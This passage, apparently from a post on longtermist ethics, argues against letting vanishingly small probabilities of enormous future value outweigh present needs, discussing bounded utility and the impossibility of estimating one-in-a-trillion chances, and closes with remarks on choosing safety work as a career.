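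The objection is stronger when the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. If survival would lead to ten trillion more lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing it is worth ten lives in expectation, which could outweigh a friend's urgent need. Bounded utility would prevent this, as it does for promises of a very long life. But *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that if the limit applies to the value of the whole world, what people should do today would, oddly, depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens lived.

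A better reason to resist such stories is that nobody can estimate chances this small. When two estimates in the same post differ by a factor of thousands, no one can tell a claimed one-in-a-trillion chance of benefit from an equal chance of harm. The claim should carry no weight until someone can explain how the action would help and why it is more likely to help than to hurt.

Caring about everyone also doesn't require people to give up everything else they value. Someone might donate a tenth of their income, or choose safety work only if they would enjoy it. If a person would like a safety job as much as their next-best option and earn as much in it, even a very small expected benefit is enough reason to take it.
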